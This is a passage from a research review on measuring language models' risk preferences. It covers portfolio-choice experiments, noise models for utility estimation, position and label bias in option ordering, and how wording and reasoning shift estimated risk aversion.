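where D is the change in the log-odds between A and B. A score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of three, enough to turn an even choice into a 75% preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored about 0.5. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, which would turn an even choice into a 94% preference. The same change would hardly be visible if the model already chose A 99.9% of the time. This is why Buchanan and Foster conclude that models have a fairly stable order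 of preference but not a stable strength of preference.

The index also makes indecisive models look better. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, 0.920, but it has the lowest κ, so all its logit gaps are small and the third option can't change them much. Dividing D by κ roughly converts the change into points of expected return. By this measure, the irrelevant portfolio shifts the comparison by about 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 2 points for Gemma 4 31B, which has the worst score.

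### How risk averse the models were

To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster left out pairs in which one portfolio dominated the other, since any risk-averse model should choose the same way. They selected pairs that differed widely in return and risk, with as little correlation as possible between the two differences. The open models answered 680 pairs and the commercial models 400, each in both orders. The commercial models answered each ordering 20 times, for a total of 16,000 answers per model.

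| Model | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.0031 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.0033 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.0048 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.0079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.0091 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.0114 |
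| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

All twelve models were risk averse, and the highest β is nearly four times the lowest. If a portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen3 8B would accept an expected return of about 8.4% to reduce the standard deviation to 20%, while Ministral 3 8B would accept about 3.3%. The two models would therefore recommend very different investments to the same client. However, the estimates for Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply when Buchanan and Foster reworded the question.

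The quadratic formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps. The corresponding measure for the commercial models ranged from 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

Another check tested the seven open models on randomly selected pairs. β changed by no more than about 12%, so the estimated attitude to risk doesn't depend much on which portfolios the researcher picks. But κ was higher in all seven models, by 7% to 47%. The random pairs were generally closer together, which suggests that the logit gap grows more slowly than the difference in utility. The formula also explained only 48% to 71% of the variation in these gaps, though some of that drop is expected because smaller differences leave less variation to explain. The assumption that κ is the same for all pairs is therefore at best an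 approximation, and β is more trustworthy than κ.

### Does a consistent ranking amount to a preference?

Buchanan and Foster think their results broadly support treating language models as agents with stable and measurable preferences. The dominance scores show that the models weren't choosing at random or by label alone. Because each comparison was a separate query, the models also can't have produced a consistent ranking by continuing a pattern from earlier answers.

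But these tests can't show which rule produced the ranking. Suppose a model divides each portfolio's expected return by its standard deviation and chooses the portfolio with the higher ratio. This is a simplified version of the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance textbooks. The model would always favour a dominating portfolio, because a higher return and a lower risk both raise the ratio. Its choices would also be transitive, because it ranks portfolios by a single number. A researcher who fitted the quadratic formula to these choices would probably also get a positive β and report that the model is risk averse.

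Some pairs of portfolios would distinguish between the two rules. A model that used the ratio would be indifferent between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 20%, because the ratios are equal. With a β of 0.005, the second is better by about 3 points of return. Nothing in the results suggests that any of the twelve models uses the ratio. The example only shows that a model can pass the tests by applying a financial formula it learned from text. Whether that counts as having a preference depends on whether the model would use the same formula elsewhere, which can't be determined from one set of portfolio questions.

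Buchanan and Foster point out that people's attitudes to risk also differ between domains. They leave open whether β would stay the same if the model reasoned at length, received fuller instructions, or chose between something other than portfolios. In a small check with written reasoning, β fell in two models and rose in two others.

The choice of models is also a limitation, since the two from OpenAI date from 2024. A β estimated from one token describes how a model chooses when a user asks for a quick answer and gives no guidance about risk. An agent that plans for several minutes before investing may not make the same trade-off.

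### Why the choice of utility function matters

Buchanan and Foster used the quadratic utility function instead of CRRA because of a problem that Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found in the standard way of adding random error to CRRA. With CRRA utility and logit noise, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to choose the riskier of two gambles, when she should be less likely to.

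Their example compares a sure $5 with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. The two have the same average utility when r is about 0.19. The table shows the formula's predictions at different values of r, assuming that the log-odds of taking the gamble equal the difference in average utility.

| r | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of taking the gamble | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
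|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | $6.90 |
| 0.19 | −0.03 | 49% | $4.96 |
| 0.32 | −0.69 | 33% | $3.89 |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | $1.93 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% | $1.11 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% | $1.03 |

The predicted chance of taking the gamble falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises. Someone with an r of 5 values the gamble at barely more than its worst outcome, yet the formula predicts that she will take it 44% of the time. This happens because CRRA utilities shrink as r grows. At an r of 5, $1 has a utility of −0.25 and $60 has a utility of almost exactly 0. The differences between utilities become small while the random error stays the same size, so the predicted chance approaches 50%.

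If a chooser takes this gamble a third of the time, a researcher can't tell whether r is 0.32 or 2. Reading a language model's logits doesn't help, because the utility formula gives a gap of −0.7 for both values if κ is 1. Measuring the gap more precisely therefore wouldn't help either. Asking about several different gambles would usually distinguish the two values, although the estimate can still be biased.

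The problem also affects the Holt-Laury list. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated the turning points for a version with payoffs 1,000 times as large. In row 5, where both prizes are equally likely, the predicted chance of taking the riskier lottery starts to rise at an r of 0.289, well within the normal human range. Larger payoffs move the turning point closer to the r at which the two lotteries are equally good.

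Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated r for 253 people from the Danish experiment by Andersen and colleagues. The standard method gave 0.66, and a method without the problem gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The corresponding discount rates were nearly the same (0.27 and 0.26). The same problem can arise with delayed payments, but mostly when they are very far in the future, and it doesn't arise in a simple choice between money now and money later.

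### What to fit instead

Apesteguia and Ballester's solution is to put the random error on r. In this random parameter model, a chooser's r varies a little from one choice to the next, and each time she takes the option that is better at that r. If r* is the value at which the two options are equally good and λ measures how steady she is, then

P(riskier option) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(r − r*)))

This probability always falls as r rises. No value of r makes a dominated option better, so the formula gives choosing one a probability of zero. For example, it rules out an answer of A in row 10 of the Holt-Laury list, whatever the value of r. Language models that answer with a lot of randomness will sometimes make such choices, so a researcher would have to leave out those questions or add a separate allowance for mistakes.

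In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) agree that the problem is real but think Apesteguia and Ballester demand too much. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome and differ only in how the better outcomes are spread. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, so she should be nearly indifferent between them. A moderately risk-averse person still cares about the better outcomes, so she should prefer the safer gamble more strongly. For such a pair, it's therefore reasonable for the chance of choosing the safer gamble to rise with risk aversion at first and then fall.

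They therefore measure the strength of a preference in money and add the random error to that amount. For a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, they compare the sure amount with the gamble's certainty equivalent. In the example above, the certainty equivalent falls from $1.93 at an r of 0.75 to $1.11 at an r of 2, so the predicted chance of taking the gamble falls as it should. Mikaelson and colleagues used much the same idea when they fitted curves to the share of sure choices.

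The method is less simple when both options are gambles. Keffert and Schweizer show that comparing the gambles' certainty equivalents works under constant absolute risk aversion, where the chooser's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on her wealth, but can cause the same problem under CRRA utility. For CRRA, they instead use the premium that would make the worse option as good as the better one, which works for the Holt-Laury list.

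In their reanalysis of the Danish data, the standard method squeezed the estimates of r into a narrow range when it assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy. Estimating the noise separately for each person brought most of the estimates into agreement with those of the better methods. The twelve models' κ values range from 0.039 to 1.482, so assuming the same noise for all of them would be a serious mistake. It would also be a serious mistake to assume that a model's noise is the same before and after fine-tuning.

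Buchanan and Foster's quadratic function avoids the problem in another way. The difference in utility between two portfolios is linear in β, so a higher β always makes the portfolio with the higher R less likely to be chosen. However, the function describes a portfolio only by its average return and average squared return, so two gambles that match on both get the same utility, even if one has a small chance of a disastrous loss.

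### Stable differences without a utility function

Researchers can also look for consistent differences between models without fitting a utility function. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. They recorded how often each model voluntarily put chips into a hand, which they call participation, and how often it raised the bet before any shared cards appeared.

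They first filled all six seats at the table with copies of the same model and played 30 sessions of 100 hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro played about 18% to 23% of hands. GPT-5.4 played about 45%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were in between. Play varied more between models than between sessions of the same model. When all six models played against one another, four kept roughly the same style, but GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini became more cautious.

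Rong and colleagues then raised the big blind, a forced bet that other players must match to enter a hand, from 10 to 200 chips while each player still started with 1,000. Claude, MiMo and DeepSeek reduced their participation the most. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini barely changed. Models that played similarly at low stakes could therefore respond quite differently to higher ones.

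These are good signs of stable differences in behaviour, but it's less clear that they are differences in attitude to risk. A model might play many hands because it overestimates its cards or expects the others to fold. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands in the mixed games, almost twice an equal share, so its aggression may have been good strategy against cautious opponents. Sun and colleagues measured perceived risk separately to avoid this problem. They found that how strongly a model responded to perceived risk depended on the task as well as the model, which is another reason not to use a κ from one task in another.

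*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) offers less reassuring evidence about such signatures. It reports how language models played a collective-risk game, in which players make payments over ten rounds to avoid a possible shared loss. Each model had a recognisable habit, but some habits changed with the prompt. Qwen3-235B paid nothing in the last round in 97% of cases in the main experiment, but in 41% when the prompt omitted a hint. Grok 4.20 appeared to pay more when the risk was higher, by an average of 6.2 units per player over the game (p = 0.009). In a rerun of the same prompt, the difference was 1.9 units and no longer statistically significant.

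## How much of the answer depends on the order of the options?

A prompt has to list one lottery first, and usually labels it A. The lottery's position and letter don't affect its value, but both can affect whether a model chooses it. Researchers often group the two effects as position bias, because A normally comes first. Order bias is the effect of the position alone, and label bias is the effect of the letter alone.

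Position bias can be strong enough to reverse an answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a GPT model chose between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star. Its answer depended on the order, and every run chose the kiss when it was listed second instead of first. People also show order effects, but typically much smaller ones. Order still affects newer models. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the labels in classification tasks changed 8.5% to 19.5% of answers, depending on the model, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. The models answered without random sampling, so chance can't explain the changes.

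### Telling order and label apart

Suppose g is how strongly a model prefers the safer of two lotteries, measured in log-odds. Let p be the advantage of coming first and l the advantage of being called A. If these effects simply add up, the log-odds of choosing the safer lottery are:

| Place of the safer lottery | Its label | Log-odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | g + p + l |
| First | B | g + p − l |
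| Second | A | g − p + l |
| Second | B | g − p − l |

Mirrored presentation normally uses only the first and last of these layouts, in which the lotteries swap places while A stays at the top. Averaging the two gives g, so they are enough to remove both effects. Measuring how much of the bias comes from the letter also requires a layout in which B comes first.

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) used all four layouts. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. GPT-4 chose whichever of the two came first 63% of the time, and preferred the label B to the label C 74% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols (#, % and *) removed most of the label bias but increased the share of answers that went to the first-listed option from 54% to 73%. They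 suggest that the model relies more on order when the labels are weaker cues.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, shuffled or removed the option letters in exam questions and measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that letters are the main cause of this variation, although some models still had a pronounced order bias without them. Long lists seem to be different. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly favoured options near the top as the list grew, even when the numbering ran backwards.

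The relative effects of letters and order can also differ between tasks for the same model. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answer when two options swapped places. On one test of judging pairs of texts, the trained model kept its choice in 79% of pairs when only the letters changed, but in only 46% when only the order changed. On another test, it kept its choice in 63% of pairs when only the letters changed, 67% when only the order changed, and 87% when both changed, as they had in training. A model fine-tuned on examples where both change can therefore do well on a test where both change and still respond to a change in either one alone.

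### Identical portfolios and close choices

When Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models pairs of identical portfolios, nine gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, averaging 58% on the label it favoured.

The result also depends on the wording. Ministral 3 8B gave its favoured label about 96% with the standard prompt but 64% when the same information appeared in a compact format. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure rose from 60% to 76%. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, though they don't give the numbers. This suggests the particular letters weren't the cause.

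The results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradict their main text, which says that models show this bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same and that it therefore has no economic consequence. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open models three kinds of pairs, each in both orders. In dominance pairs, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In trade-off pairs, the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier. In the third kind, the two portfolios were about equally good according to the model's own estimated utility function. A model that chose the same slot in both orders was choosing by position.

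| Model | Probability of the favoured label, identical portfolios | Dominance pairs decided by slot | Trade-offs decided by slot | Near-equal pairs decided by slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99.9% | 0% | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | over 99.9% | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 0% | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0% | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0% | 18% | 27% |
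| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0% | 14% | 38% |
| All seven | | 0% | 14% | 42% |

The order of the options determines the answer when the position bias is larger than the model's preference, both measured in log-odds. The average preference was 6.1 for dominance pairs, 4.2 for trade-offs and 1.8 for near-equal pairs, so the same bias affected the near-equal pairs much more.

Close choices are also the most informative for estimating β, while dominance pairs can't distinguish one risk-averse model from another. On a price list, the close choices are the rows around the switch. A researcher who checks for position bias with easy questions will probably find none, and then measure risk aversion with the questions that the bias affects most.

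The same pattern appears in other tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models judging pairs of texts have the strongest position bias when the texts are similar in quality. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models mostly knew the answer, so the order had little effect on their choices.

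*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more favourably, as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". Its evidence is that a utility model predicts new choices better when it averages over both orders, which turns always choosing the same slot into a 50–50 answer. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the bias were constant and meaningless.

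Gemma 4's results are better evidence for the indifference reading. Its scores for the two labels differed by more than 10 on average when the portfolios were identical, but its average position bias was only about 0.6 across the pairs used to estimate β. A constant bias would have been the same in both cases. Gemma 2 9B shows no sign of a special response to identical portfolios, so the indifference reading may be right for only some models.

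### What position bias does to the Holt-Laury list

Suppose a risk-neutral model answers the Holt-Laury list one row at a time. Suppose also that its log-odds of choosing the safer lottery are twice the difference in expected value (safer minus riskier, in dollars), plus 1 when the safer lottery comes first and minus 1 when it comes second.

| Row | Expected value, safer minus riskier | Log-odds without bias | Safer lottery first | Safer lottery second |
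|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.165 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | $0.83 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | $0.495 | 0.99 | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| 4 | $0.16 | 0.32 | 1.32 | −0.68 |
| 5 | −$0.175 | −0.35 | 0.65 | −1.35 |
| 6 | −$0.51 | −1.02 | −0.02 | −2.02 |
| 7 | −$0.845 | −1.69 | −0.69 | −2.69 |

The numbers are negative in all three columns from row 8 on. If we take the more likely answer in each row, the model makes five safe choices when the safer lottery comes first and two when it comes second. It therefore looks mildly risk averse in the first layout (r between 0.15 and 0.41) and strongly risk seeking in the second (r between −0.95 and −0.49). The position bias has the same effect as a 50-cent difference in expected value. Because the difference in expected value between the lotteries changes by only about 34 cents from one row to the next, the bias moves the model's switch to the riskier lottery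 by about a row and a half in each direction.

To remove the bias, Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the mirrored logit gaps:

corrected gap = ½ × (gap in the original layout − gap in the mirrored layout)

Each gap is the score for A minus the score for B. In row 4, the gap is 1.32 when the safer lottery is A. When the safer lottery is B, its log-odds are −0.68, so the gap is 0.68. Half the difference between the two gaps, (1.32 − 0.68)/2 = 0.32, is the safer lottery's log-odds without the order bias. The same calculation gives positive values in rows 1 to 4 and negative values in later rows, so the corrected list has four safe choices, as it should for a risk-neutral model.

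Correcting the gaps before counting is important because averaging the two counts of safe choices, five and two, would give 3.5 and make the model look slightly risk seeking.

Some researchers vary the order between questions instead of asking each question twice. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the gamble was Option A in 45 of 90 questions. This halves the number of queries and can work well for an average over many questions, but it would give misleading results on a price list. If the safer lottery came first in odd rows and second in even rows, the model above would choose it in rows 1, 2, 3 and 5. The total would be correct, but the model would appear to switch to the riskier lottery in row 4 and back in row 5. If the safer lottery came first in even rows instead, the model would choose it in rows 1, 2 and 4, so both the total and the pattern would be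 wrong.

### When the correction fails

The half-difference removes the bias if the bias is the same in both layouts of a pair, even if it differs between pairs. But suppose the advantage of coming first is 1.5 for the safer lottery and 0.5 for the riskier one. The corrected log-odds for the safer lottery are then too high by 0.5, and the risk-neutral model still makes five safe choices after the correction. With only two layouts, this error looks the same as a preference for the safer lottery.

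In Buchanan and Foster's results for Qwen3 8B, position bias favoured the first portfolio by an average of 0.30 in the pairs they had selected to estimate β, but favoured the second in all ten random samples of pairs, by an average of 0.99. For Qwen3 14B, the bias always favoured the first portfolio but was weaker when the average risk of the pair was higher. If position bias depends on the risk and return of the two portfolios together, it may also depend on which one comes first. Nobody has shown that it does, and for Qwen3 8B, β was almost the same in the selected pairs and a random sample.

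A changing bias is a more immediate problem for methods that estimate the bias once and subtract it from all the answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues propose one such method, which estimates a model's preference for each letter from about 5% of the questions. This takes much less computation than asking every question in several orders. But if a researcher subtracted Qwen3 8B's bias in the selected pairs from its answers to the random pairs, the correction would go in the wrong direction.

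Buchanan and Foster couldn't read all the scores from commercial models, so their estimates for these models also rely partly on a constant bias, a single advantage for A fitted across all pairs. Asking each question in both orders probably cancels much of the remaining error, but it protects less well than correcting each pair separately.

### Written reasoning can make it worse

Buchanan and Foster tested whether four small models pay more attention to the content of the options when they explain their reasoning. The position bias grew in three of the models and reversed in the fourth. In the table, a positive number is a bias towards the first portfolio. The last two columns give the bias divided by κ, which is roughly the number of points of expected return needed to offset it.

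| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning | In points of return, without | In points of return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning also made the models' choices sharper, which by itself would widen all the logit gaps. The last two columns adjust for this, and the bias still grew in every model. Llama 3.1 8B had looked almost unbiased on identical portfolios, but with reasoning, the second portfolio would have needed an extra return of about 14 points to offset being listed second.

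These results don't generalise to all tasks. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues had the same Llama model judge pairs of chatbot answers. It made the same choice in both orders for 25% of pairs without written reasoning and 68% with it. Brucks and Toubia found that asking for a justification reduced GPT-4's order bias but increased GPT-3's.

One possible explanation is that the judging tests had correct answers, which reasoning can help a model find. A choice between two reasonable portfolios has no correct answer, so the model may build a case for the option it considers first. Buchanan and Foster similarly suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the position bias. However, all four of their models are small, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models perform more evenly across positions when they answer questions about several documents.

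### Remedies and what they cost

With two options, mirrored presentation doubles the number of queries. Covering every possible order takes six queries for three portfolios and 24 for four. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues reduce the number by rotating the options so that each one appears once with each letter, which takes four queries for four options. But rotation leaves most options with the same neighbours, so Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added the reverse order when they trained their models.

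Random or unusual labels don't require extra queries, but they address only label bias and can increase order bias, as the symbols did for GPT-4. Instructions to the model didn't reduce the bias in two studies. Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order and labels were random, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to consider shuffled options without bias.

Position bias can be corrected much more precisely from the logits than from counts of answers, though the logits contain it too. Suppose a model's preference for the safer lottery is 1 in log-odds and its bias toward the first option is 5. It chooses the safer lottery 99.8% of the time when that lottery comes first and 1.8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 51%, which would take thousands of answers to distinguish from indifference. The logit gap between the first and second options is 6 when the safer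 lottery comes first and 4 when it comes second. Half the difference is the preference of 1, which corresponds to choosing the safer lottery 73% of the time without position bias. Averaging answers makes a strongly biased model look less decisive than it is, even when it gets the direction of the preference right.

Most commercial developers don't provide logits, and the score for the first token may not match the answer the model would write. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token scores with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found that, when the two differed, the written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options.

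A researcher can also remove the labels and ask the model to write out its choice, for example "the lottery that pays $40 or $32". This eliminates label bias but not order bias, and someone has to match each answer to an option. For open models, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues instead compared the probability the model assigned to the text of each option, but this usually lowered accuracy on exam questions. With lotteries, this method could also favour whichever option contains the more common numbers.

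Training a model to ignore the order of the options works on some tasks, but it changes the model, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the original behaves.

### Why a corrected estimate doesn't make single answers reliable

A user normally asks a question once, with the options in one order. In row 4 of the Holt-Laury example, the corrected log-odds imply a 58% chance of choosing the safer lottery, but the model chooses it 79% of the time in one layout and 34% in the other. The corrected figure is useful for comparing models, or one model before and after training, but it doesn't describe the model's behaviour in either layout. If a website always lists the riskier fund first, an investment assistant with this bias will recommend that fund more often than its estimated risk aversion suggests.

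A model can favour the first option in some questions and the second in others, so its average bias can be near zero even if the order changes many of its choices. *Bits or permutations?* therefore reports the share of questions in which the choice changes with the order separately from the direction of those changes. Qwen3 8B's average bias, for example, was equivalent to only about one point of return in the pairs used to estimate β, but its choice depended on the order in 20% of its trade-offs, more than for any other open model.

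Fine-tuning can also change how much the order matters without a comparable change in the estimated risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B twice toward a β of 0.0001 and came close both times. The first version treated identical portfolios less equally than the original model, with a reflexivity index of 0.61 instead of 0.84. The second, trained with added penalties for position bias and other changes, treated them almost equally.

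## How much do wording, framing and reasoning change the result?

Changing "choose" to "select" can change a model's estimated risk aversion, even though it doesn't alter what a portfolio is worth. Buchanan and Foster put their portfolio questions to seven open models in three versions. The standard version opens with "You have two options for your annual financial portfolio" and describes each portfolio in a full sentence. A compact version lists the same numbers in the form "expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%". The last version keeps the full sentences but uses synonyms, such as "comparing" portfolios and having to "select" one.

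| Model | β, standard | β, compact | β, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

All 21 estimates are positive, so the models look risk averse in every version, but how risk averse some of them look depends largely on the wording. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. To reduce the standard deviation to 20%, Llama 3.1 8B would give up about 5.3 points of return in the standard version, 0.1 in the compact version and 3.2 in the synonym version. Among the seven models, it ranks second in risk aversion in the standard version, last in the compact version and first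 in the synonym version. Gemma 4 31B would give up between 2.4 and 2.7 points in all three.

In the compact version, Llama 3.1 8B's κ halved, but the weight it gave to risk (κβ) fell by 99%, so more random answers alone don't explain the change. The choice of portfolios doesn't explain it either. Only 200 of the 680 pairs passed the filters for this model's standard estimate, but 680 randomly selected pairs in the same wording gave a β of 0.0096.

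The standard errors don't reflect any of this. They are 0.0004 for Llama's standard estimate and 0.0001 for the compact one, so the two estimates differ by more than 20 standard errors. These standard errors measure how closely the logit gaps for several hundred pairs follow the fitted formula when the wording stays the same. They don't measure variation between answers, because an open model computes the same scores each time it is given the same prompt. Adding pairs in the same wording would make the standard errors even smaller, but they still wouldn't include the effect of changing the wording.

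Suppose a researcher instead wants to know β averaged over the ways in which someone might ask. She tests m wordings with n pairs each. The variance of her estimate is roughly

s_w²/m + s_p²/(mn)

where s_w is the spread of β between wordings and s_p reflects the scatter between pairs. More pairs reduce only the second term. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three estimates have an average of 0.0050 and a standard deviation of 0.0045, so the standard error of the average is about 0.0026. Three wordings are too few to estimate the spread well, and Buchanan and Foster wrote them instead of drawing them at random, but 0.0004 is clearly far too small.

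### Reasoning and conversational models

Most of the frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were much steadier than this under 37 rewordings. A likely reason is that many newer models reason before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
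- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the options, varied whether they asked for an explanation, and gave the probabilities either directly or through a list of past outcomes. This made 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times at a temperature of 1.

The commercial models fell into two groups, each of which made similar choices. One contained GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering. The other contained the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically about 0.6 or lower between them. The reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value, compared with less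 than 0.5 for the conversational models. The open models divided in the same way, and changing the opening words of the prompt did not remove the division.

Neither group resembled the human subjects. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

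The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but often changed the conversational models' choices. Requests for an explanation had less consistent effects. Ge and colleagues asked for a letter alone, a letter plus one sentence, or a letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models closer to expected value, while asking for mathematics often moved them away again. They suggest that a model without training in mathematical reasoning may only become wordier. The format could also be responsible, since the prompt seems to invite models to write the letter first. If a conversational model does so, the explanation comes too late to improve the choice.

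Only four of the seven reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested were insensitive to requests for explanations, although their abstract describes reasoning models as insensitive to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and a request for mathematics significantly changed the answers of Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think.

### When gains become losses

A changed answer is an error only if the two questions describe the same choice. Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions, in which you first receive either $1,000 or $2,000, nearly meets this condition because the final amounts are the same in both versions. But the gamble and the sure option leave you with the same amount on average, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent and can switch without making a mistake. Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure option in both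 versions. A risk-neutral model that picked at random would meet this standard a quarter of the time and show the human pattern equally often.

Ge and colleagues changed "win" to "lose" without adding any money to compensate, so their loss questions describe different outcomes from their gain questions. They scored a model as consistent if it reversed its choice. That rule is right for someone who follows expected value. Such a person would take an 80% chance of winning $5,000 over a sure $3,500, but would accept a sure loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Someone with an r of 0.5 takes the sure option in both versions, and so gets the lowest possible score even though her attitude to risk is stable.

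People typically choose a sure gain but gamble on losses. This pattern also reverses the choice and gets full marks, which may explain why people scored better than the conversational models, a result Ge and colleagues found surprising. A low score on their measure therefore doesn't show that the framing confused a model, because ordinary caution could also produce one.

### Probabilities shown as past outcomes

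People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience instead of reading its probabilities. To approximate experience for models, Ge and colleagues replaced each description with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All seven commercial models moved away from expected value and closer to the human answers. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved little, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more, and the conversational models moved a lot. Most open models also moved a lot, even the reasoning ones. People moved toward expected value instead.

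Changing an answer here can be sensible, because a short history of outcomes may not match the gamble's probabilities. A $7 outcome with a 10% chance will be missing from about one in eight histories of 20 outcomes. The gambles on $100 and $96 differ by only 36 cents in expected value, but the difference between the averages of two independent 20-outcome histories has a standard deviation of about $15. The worse gamble will therefore have the higher average almost half the time, so a model should be judged against the outcomes it saw rather than the underlying probabilities.

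The commercial conversational models were closer to expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20. One would expect this if short histories are misleading, but not if these models lose track of long lists.

### Probabilities in words

Most people who ask an assistant for advice will write "likely" rather than "80%". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters. They first stated the probabilities as numbers, using 35 pairs of lotteries that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had designed for a survey in Vietnam. Seven models answered each pair 256 times, and Wang and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers with the same exponent α for gains and losses.

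| Respondent | α | λ | γ | Average error in predicted choice shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | |
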